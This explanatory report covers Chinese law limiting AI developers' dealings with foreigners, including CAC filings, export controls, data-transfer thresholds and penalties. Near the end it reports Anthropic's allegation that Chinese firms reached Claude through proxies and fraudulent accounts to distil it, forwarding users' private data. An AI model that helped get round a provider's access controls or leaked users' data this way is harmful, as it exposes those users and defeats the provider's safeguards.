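# Chinese legal and political limits on AI companies' engagement with foreign counterparts

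## Who can limit a Chinese AI company's dealings with foreigners?

Chinese AI companies publish research papers and open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download. They also sell services to foreign customers, and some take part in international work on the risks of advanced AI. Chinese law limits these dealings. Data rules restrict what a company may send out of the country, export controls restrict which technology it may hand over, secrecy and espionage laws restrict what its staff may tell foreigners, and exit rules can stop staff from leaving the country. Officials also give companies unpublished instructions. Most of these limits apply to any Chinese company, and only a few rules mention AI.

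Several agencies can each limit part of a Chinese AI company's dealings with foreigners. The two that matter most to an AI developer are the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, data transfers and public AI services, and the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which runs technology export controls.

### The order of rules

The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), passed by the National People's Congress (the national legislature), ranks the country's rules. The constitution ranks highest, followed by laws, which the Congress and its Standing Committee pass. The administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, rank below laws and above the rules of individual ministries. Only a law may define crimes and their punishments. A ministry may not add to anyone's obligations unless a law or a State Council regulation, decision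 or order gives it grounds.

That last condition is easy to meet in practice, because the higher rules often leave the detail to ministries. For technology exports, for example, the Foreign Trade Law lets the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and other departments list technologies that may not leave China or may leave only with a licence, and a State Council regulation governs the trade itself. MOFCOM and the science ministry jointly revise this list, known as the export catalogue. Their July 2025 revision, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), added battery manufacturing. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), known as Announcement No. 48, set out the two ministries' proposal of 16 October 2026 to add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue, and told companies to register exports of them in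 the meantime. Registration also covers any other case that MOFCOM specifies by notice, so MOFCOM can widen the duty without going back to the State Council or the legislature.

All ministry rules have equal rank. If two conflict, the State Council resolves the conflict. If a subject falls under several ministries, they must issue rules jointly or ask the State Council to regulate it. This equality helps companies little, because MOFCOM's permission to export a technology does not oblige CAC to let the accompanying data leave China.

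Ministries also issue notices and opinions, which are not legally enforceable in themselves, according to DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), a study from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. Informal guidance, such as a phone call, a remark at a meeting or a request to wait, has no formal legal rank. The Legislation Law requires ministries to publish their rules, but this requirement does not cover informal requests.

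A request can still be risky to ignore, as the ride-hailing company DiDi found. In 2021 CAC reportedly asked DiDi to delay its New York share listing until it had reviewed the company's cybersecurity. Chinese law did not then require approval for the listing, and DiDi went ahead, raising US$4.4 billion. Two days later CAC opened its first cybersecurity review and barred DiDi from registering new users. It soon ordered app stores to remove DiDi's apps. Eight days into the review, it published a draft rule that would require such reviews before many foreign listings. A year later it fined DiDi US$1.2 billion for breaches of three data laws and withheld the full decision on national security grounds. DigiChina suspected that politics mattered more than data security, partly because the review ran far past its time limit. Because the full decision is secret, outsiders cannot tell how much of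 the penalty was for DiDi's data practices and how much was for ignoring the request, so another company's lawyers would have to advise it to assume that ignoring a request could bring a similar penalty.

Broad wording gives officials further discretion. Under the Legislation Law, provisions should be "explicit, specific", but security rules often are not. One example is State Council Order No. 841, the exit and entry regulation in force since 15 September 2026 (full text in Xinhua, *受权发布丨国务院关于出境入境管理的规定*, 2026). Under Article 4, a citizen who breaks export control or technology trade rules in a way that "may endanger" industrial or technological security can be barred from leaving China. The article defines neither kind of security. It lets "commerce and other relevant" departments decide but does not name the others, and under Article 6 those departments need not tell the person about the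 decision if doing so might affect national security.

Some rules are more precise. In ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), MOFCOM's spokesman said that most technologies on the draft export list come with specific technical indicators, so that companies can tell what is restricted. Engineers can check a model against such indicators, but there is no similar test for whether a conversation threatens "technological security", so a cautious company will avoid anything close to what it thinks is prohibited.

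Courts could narrow such phrases over time, but they have done little to narrow those that apply to CAC. DigiChina found no lawsuit against the central CAC. In 2019, a Harbin court ruled that the city's cyberspace office was not an administrative organ that a citizen could sue, though Shanghai's office seems to have accepted being a defendant the following year. A company that fails CAC's review of a data transfer can ask only CAC to reconsider, and CAC's second decision is final.

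### The authorities

CAC is both a state regulator and a Communist Party office. Its Party name is the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and Xi Jinping chairs that commission. The State Council lists CAC among the institutions directly under the Party's Central Committee. It grew out of the propaganda system, and DigiChina noted in 2022 that its director was also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. Three laws passed in 2016 and 2021 on cybersecurity, data security and personal information extended its reach from online content to data leaving the country. According to an interview in The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023), CAC's Party status gives it more political clout than an ordinary ministry.

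The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) decides which technology exports are controlled and issues the licences. It can also bar people from leaving China under Order No. 841, and it helps counter foreign sanctions. The science ministry has a narrower role. It has revised the export catalogue with MOFCOM since 2001 and co-signs rules on AI. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, houses the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks, and it oversees Chinese investment abroad with MOFCOM. A developer that wants a foreign shareholder or a foreign headquarters will have to deal with both the NDRC and MOFCOM.

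Two bodies deal with secrets. The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service, investigates suspected spying. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection supervises how organisations classify and guard state secrets. Like CAC, it appears to be the state name of a Party office. Both bodies can look into a researcher's contact with foreigners without an AI-specific rule.

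The foreign ministry has few direct powers over companies. Border officers may rely on its travel warnings when they advise a citizen against a trip, and its embassies can verify what a citizen did abroad. If that conduct was unlawful and harmed national security or interests, provincial governments may then bar the person from leaving China again. Provincial cyberspace offices also receive the filings that AI companies must make.

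The Party leads all of these authorities. The Legislation Law puts lawmaking under Party leadership, and some Party organs, such as the Central National Security Commission, have no state counterpart. Many Party documents are also not public. In 2018 the Supreme People's Court held that Party documents, including those issued jointly with the government, generally fall outside the rules on open government information. A ministry official may therefore apply a Party decision to a company that never sees the text.

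### CAC registration of public AI services

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first go to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which CAC issued with the National Development and Reform Commission, the science ministry and four other agencies, impose this duty on services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023. They do not cover pure research or tools that companies use without offering them to the public.

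According to Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) in *Cybersecurity 2026*, the company makes two filings, one for its algorithm with the central CAC and one for its generative AI service with the provincial office. Algorithm filing began with recommendation systems, under rules that DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* dates to 1 March 2022. A product that only calls a model somebody else has already filed needs a lighter registration with the local office.

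Filing a model can involve testing and review by officials as well as paperwork. *Communist AI?* (Davies, 2024) cites a Financial Times report that CAC officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba and start-ups with politically sensitive questions, some about Xi. According to The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*, officials also examined training data and safety procedures, and an employee of a Hangzhou company described months of trial and error.

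ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes a dispute among scholars over whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, cites lawyers who observe that many AI firms now only register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, writes that regulators withheld acceptance until they "felt satisfied" with a model's safety and security, which in practice made registration a licence. Zhang and Sheehan may be describing different companies. A firm that builds on another's model can use the light local procedure, while a developer with its own model faces the kind of testing that the Hangzhou employee described. Sheehan's account better fits the large developers that foreign safety researchers most want to reach.

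The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) approves generative AI services in large numbers. Its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) lists 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications as of 31 October 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the totals ten months earlier at 748 and 435. CAC's power over a developer comes more from when it grants approval than from whether it does, because a delay of a few months can use up most of a model's commercial life.

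The developer also returns to CAC with each new service. CAC reviews the developer's data transfers, can order its apps out of stores, and oversees an investment fund that takes "golden shares", small stakes with special rights, in major digital companies. If a CAC official suggested that the developer skip a conference abroad, no rule on AI services would cover the matter, but refusing would annoy an office whose cooperation the company will need again within months. This is an inference from CAC's powers and the DiDi affair, not from any known case of CAC delaying a filing because of foreign contacts. The inference is weaker for a laboratory that releases weights and runs no public service in China.

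### Forms of engagement

Engagement means any act by which a company gives foreign counterparts information, access or a promise. Different acts bring in different authorities:

- Publishing means releasing papers, code or model weights to everyone. MOFCOM's export rules bear on it first, although the draft AI controls leave out technology that is already public.
- Sharing test results means sending a foreign laboratory or institute the findings of safety tests, perhaps with the prompts behind them. Data rules and secrecy rules can both apply.
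- Lending a model to an outside tester means giving an evaluator abroad access to it, through an online interface or as a copy of the weights. Announcement No. 48 counts licensing Chinese technology for use abroad as a form of export.
- Reporting an incident means telling a foreign government or company about a malfunction, a misuse or a security breach. The report may describe weaknesses that Chinese officials regard as sensitive.
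- Answering a regulator means handing a foreign authority the documents or data it demands. Here the Ministry of Justice comes in. On 19 August 2026 it found that EU investigators had overstepped their jurisdiction in a subsidy inquiry into the online retailer JD.com, as a Shenzhen government trade bulletin, the 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), recorded.
- Attending a meeting means sending a person, who must be free to leave China and must watch what they say on arrival.
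- Signing a commitment means making a public promise about future conduct, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made around the Seoul summit in 2024. A signature carries no data or technology across the border, so the published rules have little hold on it and informal guidance matters most.

### The main rules, 2017 to 2026

Since 2021, several of these limits have moved from ministry rules into higher-ranking legislation. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) traces China's measures against foreign sanctions from MOFCOM rules to a law in June 2021, followed by State Council regulations in 2025 and 2026. The State Council also combined rules on investment abroad that NDRC and MOFCOM had issued separately, according to Mayer Brown's *China Issues New Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026). The higher-ranking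 legislation gives ministries the legal basis they need to impose new duties of their own.

The government has also been issuing rules faster. The State Council issued four relevant regulations between April and July 2026, and the first two took effect on publication, according to Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026). Song and Guan, of the law firm Han Kun, note that officials may apply Order No. 841 together with the rules on exports, technology and data.

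| In force | Rule | Rank | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Cybersecurity Law (amended from January 2026) | Law | Network security |
| 28 June 2017 | National Intelligence Law | Law | Duty to support intelligence work |
| 1 December 2020 | Export Control Law | Law | Military and dual-use items |
| 18 January 2021 | Foreign investment security review measures | Ministry rule | Foreign stakes in sensitive firms |
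| 10 June 2021 | Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | Law | Retaliation against sanctions |
| 1 September 2021 | Data Security Law | Law | Important and core data |
| 1 November 2021 | Personal Information Protection Law | Law | Personal data |
| 1 March 2022 | Recommendation algorithm provisions | CAC rule | Algorithm filing |
| 1 September 2022 | Data export security assessment measures | CAC rule | CAC review of transfers |
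| 1 July 2023 | Counter-Espionage Law, revised | Law | Spying |
| 15 August 2023 | Generative AI measures | Joint ministry rule | Public AI services |
| 22 March 2024 | Cross-border data flow provisions | CAC rule | Exemptions and thresholds |
| 1 May 2024 | State Secrets Law, revised | Law | Classified information |
| 1 January 2025 | Network data security regulations | State Council regulation | Detail for the three data laws |
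| 23 March 2025 | Order No. 803 | State Council regulation | Carrying out the sanctions law |
| 7 April 2026 | Order No. 834 | State Council regulation | Supply chain security |
| 13 April 2026 | Order No. 835 | State Council regulation | Foreign claims of jurisdiction |
| 1 July 2026 | Order No. 837 | State Council regulation | Investment abroad |
| 15 September 2026 | Order No. 841 | State Council regulation | Exit and entry |
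| 16 October 2026 | Announcement No. 48 | Ministry announcement | Draft AI export controls; interim registration |

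## When may a developer send user data or training data abroad?

A Chinese developer may send data abroad freely if the data include neither personal information nor "important data", the legal term for data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) confirmed this in a Q&A in April 2025, which DLA Piper (2025) summarised. Raw user conversations will rarely meet that condition, because people type their names, illnesses and employers' documents into chatbots. A developer that wants to share such conversations must count the people they concern and identify the sensitive details. Depending on the result, it may need a CAC security assessment, a standard contract with the foreign recipient, or certification by an approved body.

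Sending data abroad includes giving foreigners access to data stored in China. CAC's draft certification rules of January 2025 applied to foreigners who view or download personal information stored there, Global Times reported. A foreign evaluator with a login to a chat database in Hangzhou would therefore count as a recipient, even without saving anything.

### How the three laws fit together

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of critical information infrastructure to keep personal information and important data in China and to pass a security assessment before sending any abroad. Critical information infrastructure means systems whose failure would endanger the country, such as power grids and payment networks. The Data Security Law of 2021 extended the controls on important data to every company and created a more strictly controlled class called core data.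 The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, set the conditions for sending personal information abroad.

CAC treats these three laws as the foundation of its transfer rules, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer* (2025). The State Council added detail in its network data regulations (*网络数据安全管理条例*), in force since January 2025. CAC has also issued separate measures for each route. The laws apply together, so if a hospital manager pastes patient records into a chatbot, the text is personal information and may also be important data, in which case a developer exporting it must satisfy both sets of rules.

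Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 did not change the transfer thresholds. They raised the maximum fines and extended the law to more conduct abroad. For unlawful transfers by infrastructure operators, the amended law now refers to the penalties in other laws. The amendments also added an article on AI, which promises state support for research and calls for stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision, but creates no separate permission for sharing data on safety grounds.

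The numerical thresholds come from CAC's provisions of 22 March 2024, which override its older measures wherever they differ. The *数据出境安全评估办法* (CAC's 2022 assessment measures) required a security assessment once a company had sent abroad personal information on 100,000 people since 1 January of the previous year. The 2024 provisions raised the threshold to 1 million people and restart the count every January.

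### Personal, sensitive, important and core data

Personal information is any recorded information about an identified or identifiable person. Anonymised information is excluded, but the Personal Information Protection Law treats information as anonymised only if nobody can use it to identify the person and nobody can reverse the process. Replacing names with codes is only "de-identification", and the data are still personal information, because whoever holds the key can restore the names.

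Sensitive personal information is information whose leak or misuse could easily harm someone's dignity, safety or property. The law's examples include biometric data, religious belief, health, financial accounts and a person's movements. It also counts all information about children under 14 as sensitive. These details are hard to find in chat logs because a user may mention a diagnosis while asking for a recipe, whereas an online shop stores card numbers in a known column of its database.

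The network data regulations define important data as data from particular fields, groups or regions, or of a certain precision and scale, that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety if leaked, altered or used illegally. The Data Security Law defines core data as data that concern national security, the lifelines of the economy, major aspects of people's livelihood or major public interests.

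Officials make the final decision on which data are important. A national coordination body oversees the work, and each ministry and region draws up a catalogue for its own field. Companies must identify and report data that might qualify. However, Xinhua's *China issues regulations on cross-border data flows* (2024) explained that a company need not apply for an assessment on this ground until an authority has notified it that the data are important or has publicly designated them as important.

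That safeguard works less well for a chatbot developer than for a carmaker, which chooses what its sensors record and can learn from its own regulator which records are important. A chatbot developer receives whatever its users paste in, including data that another ministry has classed as important. That ministry would have notified the user's employer, and the developer may never learn of the classification. The 2024 provisions do not specify how thoroughly the developer must search for such data before exporting a set of conversations.

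Important data can leave China with approval. In its April 2025 answers, CAC reported that by that March it had assessed 44 applications involving important data and rejected seven. The applications covered 509 items of important data, of which CAC allowed 325 to leave. The rejection rate of about one in six is lower than the wording of the laws might suggest, but companies with doubtful cases may never apply.

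Under the network data regulations, a company that handles personal information on more than 10 million people must also meet some of the duties of an important-data handler, such as naming a person and an office responsible for data security. The largest chatbot companies will exceed that number, but that alone does not make their user data important data.

### Which route a transfer needs

The table shows the thresholds for companies that do not run critical infrastructure. The figures follow Hao's (2024) English translation, *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*, except at the boundaries, where they follow the Chinese text reprinted by the bank SMBC. Hao's translation exempts transfers of data on "not more than" 100,000 people, but the Chinese text exempts only transfers of data on fewer than 100,000, so a company that reaches exactly 100,000 needs a contract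 or certification.

| What the company sends abroad in a calendar year | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Important data, any amount | Security assessment |
| Non-sensitive personal information on 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal information on 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Non-sensitive personal information on 100,000 people or more, but fewer than 1 million | Standard contract or certification |
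| Sensitive personal information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Non-sensitive personal information on fewer than 100,000 people, and nothing sensitive | None of the three |

An infrastructure operator needs an assessment to send any amount of personal information or important data abroad, unless one of the exemptions below covers the transfer. The authorities tell operators when they fall into this group.

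Xie, Chen and Liu (2024), in *数据跨境流动新规正式生效*, point out that a company sending sensitive data on fewer than 10,000 people abroad must still sign the contract or obtain certification. This requirement has no minimum number of people, so it applies even to one user's medical history.

CAC counts each person once, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, so a thousand conversations with one user add one to the total. Companies subtract exempt transfers, such as those needed to perform a contract with the person, before they compare the total with the thresholds, according to *春和景明，波澜不惊* (Duan, Hu and colleagues, 2024).

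#### Security assessment

CAC runs this route itself, and the company may send nothing until it has passed.

1. The company assesses its own transfer. It examines whether the purpose and scope are lawful and necessary, how sensitive the data are, what risks they pose to the country and to individuals, and whether the recipient can protect them.
2. It agrees a legal document with the recipient that sets out who must protect the data and how. The Cyberspace Administration of China (2022) advised companies to make any signed agreement take effect only after approval, so that a rejection does not leave them with losses.
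3. It files the application with the provincial cyberspace office, which has five working days to check that the papers are complete.
4. The central CAC has seven working days to decide whether to accept the case and normally 45 more to assess it. It can take longer over complex cases.
5. CAC approves the transfer, rejects it, or finds that it needs no assessment. In the last case the company may use another lawful route. A company that disagrees with the result has 15 working days to ask for a second review.

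The official periods add up to 57 working days, more than eleven weeks, not counting any extension or the time needed to prepare the papers. An approval lasts three years, and CAC can extend it for three more. The approval covers only the purpose, scope, types and scale of data stated in the application.

CAC also asks whether the transfer is necessary. In its April 2025 answers, it explained that for personal information it considers the need for the transfer itself, the number of people affected and the range of details sent, according to Geopolitechs' *China Further Clarify Its Outbound Data flow Policy* and DLA Piper. Safety researchers will find it harder to justify the scope in advance than a bank that sends the same fields to its head office every month, because they often learn which records they need only after looking at the first batch.

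#### Standard contract

The company and the foreign recipient sign CAC's model contract, and may add terms that don't contradict it. The transfer can begin once the contract takes effect, which makes this route much faster than a security assessment. The company must file the contract with the provincial cyberspace office within ten working days of that date, along with an assessment of how the transfer affects the people whose data is sent.

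The contract's terms may still deter some foreign partners. The recipient must accept supervision by Chinese regulators, and Chinese law governs the contract. If the recipient's own government asks for the data, the recipient must tell the Chinese company immediately. People whose data the recipient holds can enforce parts of the contract against it. A private laboratory might agree to all this, but most government institutes that test AI models would probably refuse, because they would be accepting supervision by a foreign regulator.

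#### Certification

In October 2025, CAC and the market regulator issued the final certification measures, which took effect on 1 January 2026. An approved body checks how the company handles personal information and issues a certificate valid for three years. The numerical limits are the same as for the standard contract, and certification cannot cover important data. A company may not split a large transfer into small ones to avoid an assessment. Certification suits a company that regularly transfers data within its corporate group better than a laboratory that wants to share one set of logs.

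### Exemptions, and what they leave in place

Some transfers need none of the three routes, however many people's data they include. The 2024 provisions exempt personal information that a company must send to make or perform a contract with the person (such as a hotel booking), to manage employees under lawful employment rules, or to protect life, health or property in an emergency. The network data regulations also allow transfers a company must make to fulfil its legal duties. None of these exemptions covers important data.

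The emergency exemption is the most useful one for AI safety work. If a user told a chatbot that he was about to attack a named person abroad, the developer could send the necessary details to people able to stop him. The exemption would not cover sending thousands of old conversations for research on violent users.

Another exemption lets a company process in China personal information that it collected abroad and send it out again, provided it adds no personal information or important data from China. A developer with many foreign users could build a sample of misuse from their conversations and send it abroad. The provisions do not make clear whether a conversation counts as collected abroad when a user in Brazil sends it directly to a server in Beijing, so a careful company would collect it on a server outside China. The company would also have to follow the privacy law of the user's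 country.

Each free-trade zone may publish a "negative list" of data that still need one of the three routes, and companies in the zone may send any other data abroad without them. According to Geopolitechs' translation of CAC's April 2025 answers, such lists cover 17 fields, including cars, medicines, retail and deep-sea industries. Hunton noted that a zone can also adopt another zone's list for the same industry. Beijing's 2024 list includes AI training data. The exemption applies only to companies inside the zone, so a laboratory elsewhere in the city cannot use it.

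An exempt company still has duties under the Personal Information Protection Law. Before any transfer, it must tell people the recipient's identity, the purpose of the transfer, and how to exercise their rights. It must also assess how the transfer could affect them and keep a record of the assessment for at least three years. If it relies on their consent, it needs separate consent for the transfer abroad, and a general clause in the terms of service is not enough. It can instead rely on some other grounds, such as a contract with the person or a legal duty, but research on misuse fits few of them.

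Since July 2026, a developer that moves data as part of an investment abroad has also had to comply with the State Council's rules on outbound investment, which apply alongside the three routes, according to Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026*. Officials can consider the effect of the transfer when they review an investment for security risks. A company that opened a research office in Singapore and gave it access to Chinese user logs might need to use one of the three routes and also comply with the investment rules.

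### Training data

The same classes and thresholds apply to training data, although it covers more people. A text collection gathered from the Chinese web will contain names, job histories and complaints posted by identifiable people. The Personal Information Protection Law lets companies use information that people have made public, within reasonable limits, but the transfer rules do not exempt it. Read literally, they would require a security assessment before a developer exported a collection that identified 1 million people in China, even if every page was publicly available.

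A developer can reduce the problem when it builds the collection. The network data regulations require companies to delete or anonymise personal information that automated tools unavoidably collect without consent. A company that did this well would have far fewer people to count. Important data are harder to remove, because a collection bought from a hospital group or a mapping company may be valuable precisely because it contains the records that officials want to protect.

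The draft export controls of October 2026 would also limit the export of models, banning it for large models trained on core data and restricting it for models trained on important data, according to a state-linked account cited in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

### Penalties

The size of a fine depends mainly on which kind of data a company sent.

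| Law and breach | Fine on the company | Fine on responsible staff |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Information Protection Law, company refuses to correct a breach | Up to RMB 1 million | RMB 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Personal Information Protection Law, serious breach | Up to RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover | RMB 100,000 to 1 million |
| Data Security Law, important data sent abroad unlawfully | RMB 100,000 to 1 million | RMB 10,000 to 100,000 |
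| Data Security Law, the same in serious circumstances | RMB 1 million to 10 million | RMB 100,000 to 1 million |
| Data Security Law, breach of core data rules that endangers national sovereignty, security or development interests | RMB 2 million to 10 million | No separate amount |
| Cybersecurity Law, security failure that causes a large data leak | RMB 500,000 to 2 million | RMB 50,000 to 200,000 |

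The turnover rule is the main financial risk for a large developer. DiDi could not have been fined US$1.2 billion without it, because the fixed cap of RMB 50 million is about US$7 million. The highest fines for personal information can therefore exceed those for important or core data, even though important and core data are more closely tied to national security.

Officials can also suspend the service or revoke the company's licence, and either could cost a chatbot company more than the fine. For serious breaches of the personal information law, they can temporarily bar managers from senior posts. Prosecutors can bring charges if the conduct is a crime, and the Criminal Law allows up to seven years in prison for the most serious cases of unlawfully supplying personal information.

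### An example: 50,000 conversations that show misuse

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai finds 50,000 conversations in which users tried to run scams, write malicious code or harass people. A foreign laboratory wants the conversations to train a filter. The Shanghai laboratory does not run critical infrastructure, is outside any free-trade zone and has sent no other personal information abroad this year. The conversations come from 40,000 users in China and mention another 5,000 identifiable people, most of them intended victims. Of these 45,000 people, 12,000 have sensitive details in the data, such as bank accounts or illnesses.

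The raw conversations cover 45,000 people, well below 100,000, but they include sensitive details about 12,000, which exceeds the limit of 10,000. The laboratory therefore needs a security assessment and should expect to wait at least eleven weeks. It must also convince CAC that the foreign laboratory needs all 12,000 people's details to build a filter, which would be difficult.

If the laboratory removes all data about 9,000 of the 12,000, 36,000 people remain, 3,000 of them with sensitive details, and a standard contract is enough. If it removes all 12,000, 33,000 people remain and it needs none of the three routes.

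Earlier transfers in the same year count toward the total. If the laboratory had already sent non-sensitive data on 80,000 people to a foreign analytics company that year, the new transfer would bring the total to 113,000, and the laboratory would need a contract. But if 15,000 people appeared in both sets, they would be counted once, and the total would be 98,000, which is under the limit.

Consent is a bigger obstacle than any of these numbers. The laboratory would have to ask 33,000 people for permission to send evidence of their misconduct, or of a scam against them, to a foreign company. Few scammers would agree, and the laboratory may have no way to contact their victims. It could look for a legal ground other than consent, but no published rule names safety research as one. So even a transfer of raw data too small to require any of the three routes could still be unlawful.

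**Anonymised conversations.** If the laboratory anonymises the text properly, the personal information rules, including the consent requirement, no longer apply. The 2024 provisions also exempt data from academic cooperation that contain no personal information or important data. The laboratory could then send all 50,000 conversations abroad without a filing.

Deleting names and account numbers would not achieve this. A scam message may quote the victim's employer and home town, and a user's code may contain the address of a private server. The laboratory also still has the original logs. If it could search them to match an exported conversation to its author, a strict regulator could say that the process is reversible and the data are only de-identified. It is safer to rewrite each conversation, keeping the method of misuse but changing the wording and removing personal details, and to delete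 any that cannot be rewritten this way.

This gives the foreign partner less than it wanted. It can still train a filter to recognise a type of scam, but it cannot see whether one user came back forty times with small variations, which is often how a developer spots an organised group. The partner would also have to trust the laboratory's rewriting, because it could not check the originals.

Anonymising does not help if the content is important data. A conversation in which someone probes the controls of a Chinese power station could still endanger security after every name is removed. The laboratory would have to set such cases aside before export, and the rules on secrets and technology exports might also apply.

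### The probe of DeepSeek and Moonshot

In September 2026, CAC reportedly began investigating two leading Chinese developers over user data that may have reached an American competitor. The public record consists of the competitor's allegations, press reports citing unnamed sources, and official Chinese statements about other matters.

#### What Anthropic alleged

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. The report accused seven Chinese companies of covertly using Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, and the companies allegedly reached it through proxy services and thousands of fraudulent accounts.

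Anthropic said the material from three of the seven companies included conversations with their own users. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude within ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek allegedly picked out users who reached its models through certain coding tools and passed some of their requests to Claude. Xiaomi allegedly answered users with its own model but later replayed saved conversations through Claude.

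Anthropic described some of what it had received. A Moonshot user, whom it judged likely to be linked to the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An engineer at a major state-owned company had exposed internal code and working passwords. Engineers building a case management system for a city police force had sent requests through DeepSeek. Their system included a tool that used national ID numbers to compare people's movements with police records.

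Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot and 12.1 million to DeepSeek over different periods. These totals cover each company's whole distillation campaign, so they do not measure how many users' conversations left China.

Anthropic could see the requests that arrived at its servers, so it has direct evidence of what they contained. Its claim about who sent them depends on tracing traffic through proxy accounts, which it says it did with high confidence. It has not published the logs, and it competes with the companies it accuses. It acknowledged that it did not know whether Moonshot had told customers about the forwarding.

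#### What CAC reportedly did

The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* first reported the investigation on 22 September, citing people with knowledge of the matter. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) quotes a post in which one of the reporters wrote that CAC had summoned all seven companies, then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot because of the examples Anthropic gave. Officials went to both companies' offices and interviewed executives and staff to judge how serious the leak was, according to the Russian agency Sputnik's Chinese service. The government reportedly feared that military, police and company data had become visible to the American side.

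Stan wrote that regulators had not yet decided on a penalty and that neither company had commented publicly. Rahmoune (2026) reported in *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* that other Chinese AI companies had started checking their own systems. These later articles draw on The Information's reporting, so they do not independently confirm it.

The reported focus of the probe suggests that CAC cares more about the leak than about distillation. Alibaba is not the focus, although Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to it, far more than to anyone else. Xiaomi is not the focus either, although Anthropic accused it of sending user conversations to Claude. Anthropic described the Xiaomi data as involving hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages, many of them reached through services popular in America and Europe, and did not mention any Chinese police or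 military material.

#### What Chinese officials have said

CAC has not publicly confirmed the investigation. Two other ministries had rejected American accusations of distillation before Anthropic published its report, but neither ministry's statement concerned the export of user data. After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that the practice was widespread in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). On 9 September, the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded to a similar accusation from American law enforcement and intelligence agencies by asking the United States not to smear China.

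#### What the companies might have breached

If Anthropic's account is right, DeepSeek and Moonshot supplied personal information to a foreign recipient each time they forwarded a conversation that identified someone. They could hardly have signed CAC's standard contract with Anthropic while hiding their identities from it. Users who thought they were talking to Kimi could not have given separate consent to a transfer they knew nothing about. The exemption for small transfers would not cover records of people's movements, because those records are sensitive personal information.

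It is less clear whether the companies unlawfully exported important data. The police force or the state-owned company may have known that its data were important, but the chatbot developer may never have received a notice. CAC could avoid that question by relying on the personal information law, which also allows the larger fine.

No finding or penalty had become public by early December 2026. Meanwhile, on 22 October, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another of the seven companies that CAC had reportedly summoned, had completed MOFCOM's new registration for exporting AI technology. The announcement did not list Moonshot as having registered, which may mean only that it had not yet applied or that its application was still pending.

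## May a company answer a foreign regulator or court?

A Chinese company may not give a foreign court or law-enforcement body any data stored in China unless the Chinese authorities approve. The ban has no minimum amount, so it applies even to a single email. Officials have relaxed it in practice for civil lawsuits. Since April 2026, however, they have had the power to forbid cooperation with particular foreign investigations, and they have used it twice against the European Union.

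### What the two laws prohibit

Article 36 of the Data Security Law, in DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), has the Chinese authorities handle foreign requests for data, under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. Organisations and individuals in China must not provide data stored there to "the justice or law enforcement institutions of foreign countries" without approval. The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, so the ban covers source code, test results and model documentation as well as user data. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law, translated by China Justice Observer, repeats the ban for personal information.

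The legislature widened Article 36 as it drafted the law. Zhou, Li and Chen (2021) report in *How would the Data Security Law Impact Cross-Border Compliance Investigations and Litigations?* that the first draft covered only law-enforcement agencies, and that the first two drafts covered only data that a foreign agency had requested. The final text added courts and dropped the reference to a request. A company therefore needs approval whether it volunteers data or answers a subpoena.

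The answer depends on where the company first stores the data. Zhou and colleagues think that Article 36 does not cover data generated in China but collected and stored directly on a foreign server. But if a company first stores the data in China and then sends it to its foreign office, they advise getting approval before that office passes it to an agency. Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan count as foreign for this purpose.

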